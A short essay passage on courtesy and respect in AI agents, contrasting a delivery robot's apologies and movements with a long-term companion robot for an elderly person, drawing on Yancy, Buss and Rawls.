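A delivery robot spends a minute at each door. If it says "thank you", the customer will probably treat this like a thank-you printed on a receipt, and it matters little whether the robot means it. A customer who dislikes its manners can change an instruction in the app, so an outdated custom does limited damage. The robot's tasks are also narrow enough for scenario checks to cover most of what goes wrong. It does need to represent whom it has wronged. If it damages a neighbour's tulips, the company's system should send the apology and voucher to the neighbour, not to the customer who ordered the parcel.

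Even this robot can express disrespect without speaking. LSE's *The Moral Gravity of Mere Trifles* discusses the philosopher George Yancy, a Black man who describes how other people's small signs of wariness "confiscated" his humanity. A robot that had learned to steer wide of some pedestrians could send much the same signal several hundred times a day. Its designers would have to check its movements for this, since they couldn't detect it using rules about what the robot says.

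The losses are more serious when the agent is a companion that lives with someone for years. An elderly person who lives alone may hear "good morning" from nobody else, and Buss, following John Rawls, connects courteous treatment with people's confidence that their lives and plans are worth something. If the person believes the companion cares, and it doesn't, its good manners mislead them every day. If they know it only follows rules, they may still enjoy the greeting, but it can't give them what a neighbour's greeting would.

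The companion will also outlast some of the customs it started with. A resident who always refused help with the dishes may want it after a bereavement but keep refusing out of habit. When a visiting son talks over his mother as though she weren't in the room, a companion that only copies the household's manners will learn to do the same. Its designers can prove that it always offers help and always accepts a refusal, even though those may be the wrong rules for this home.
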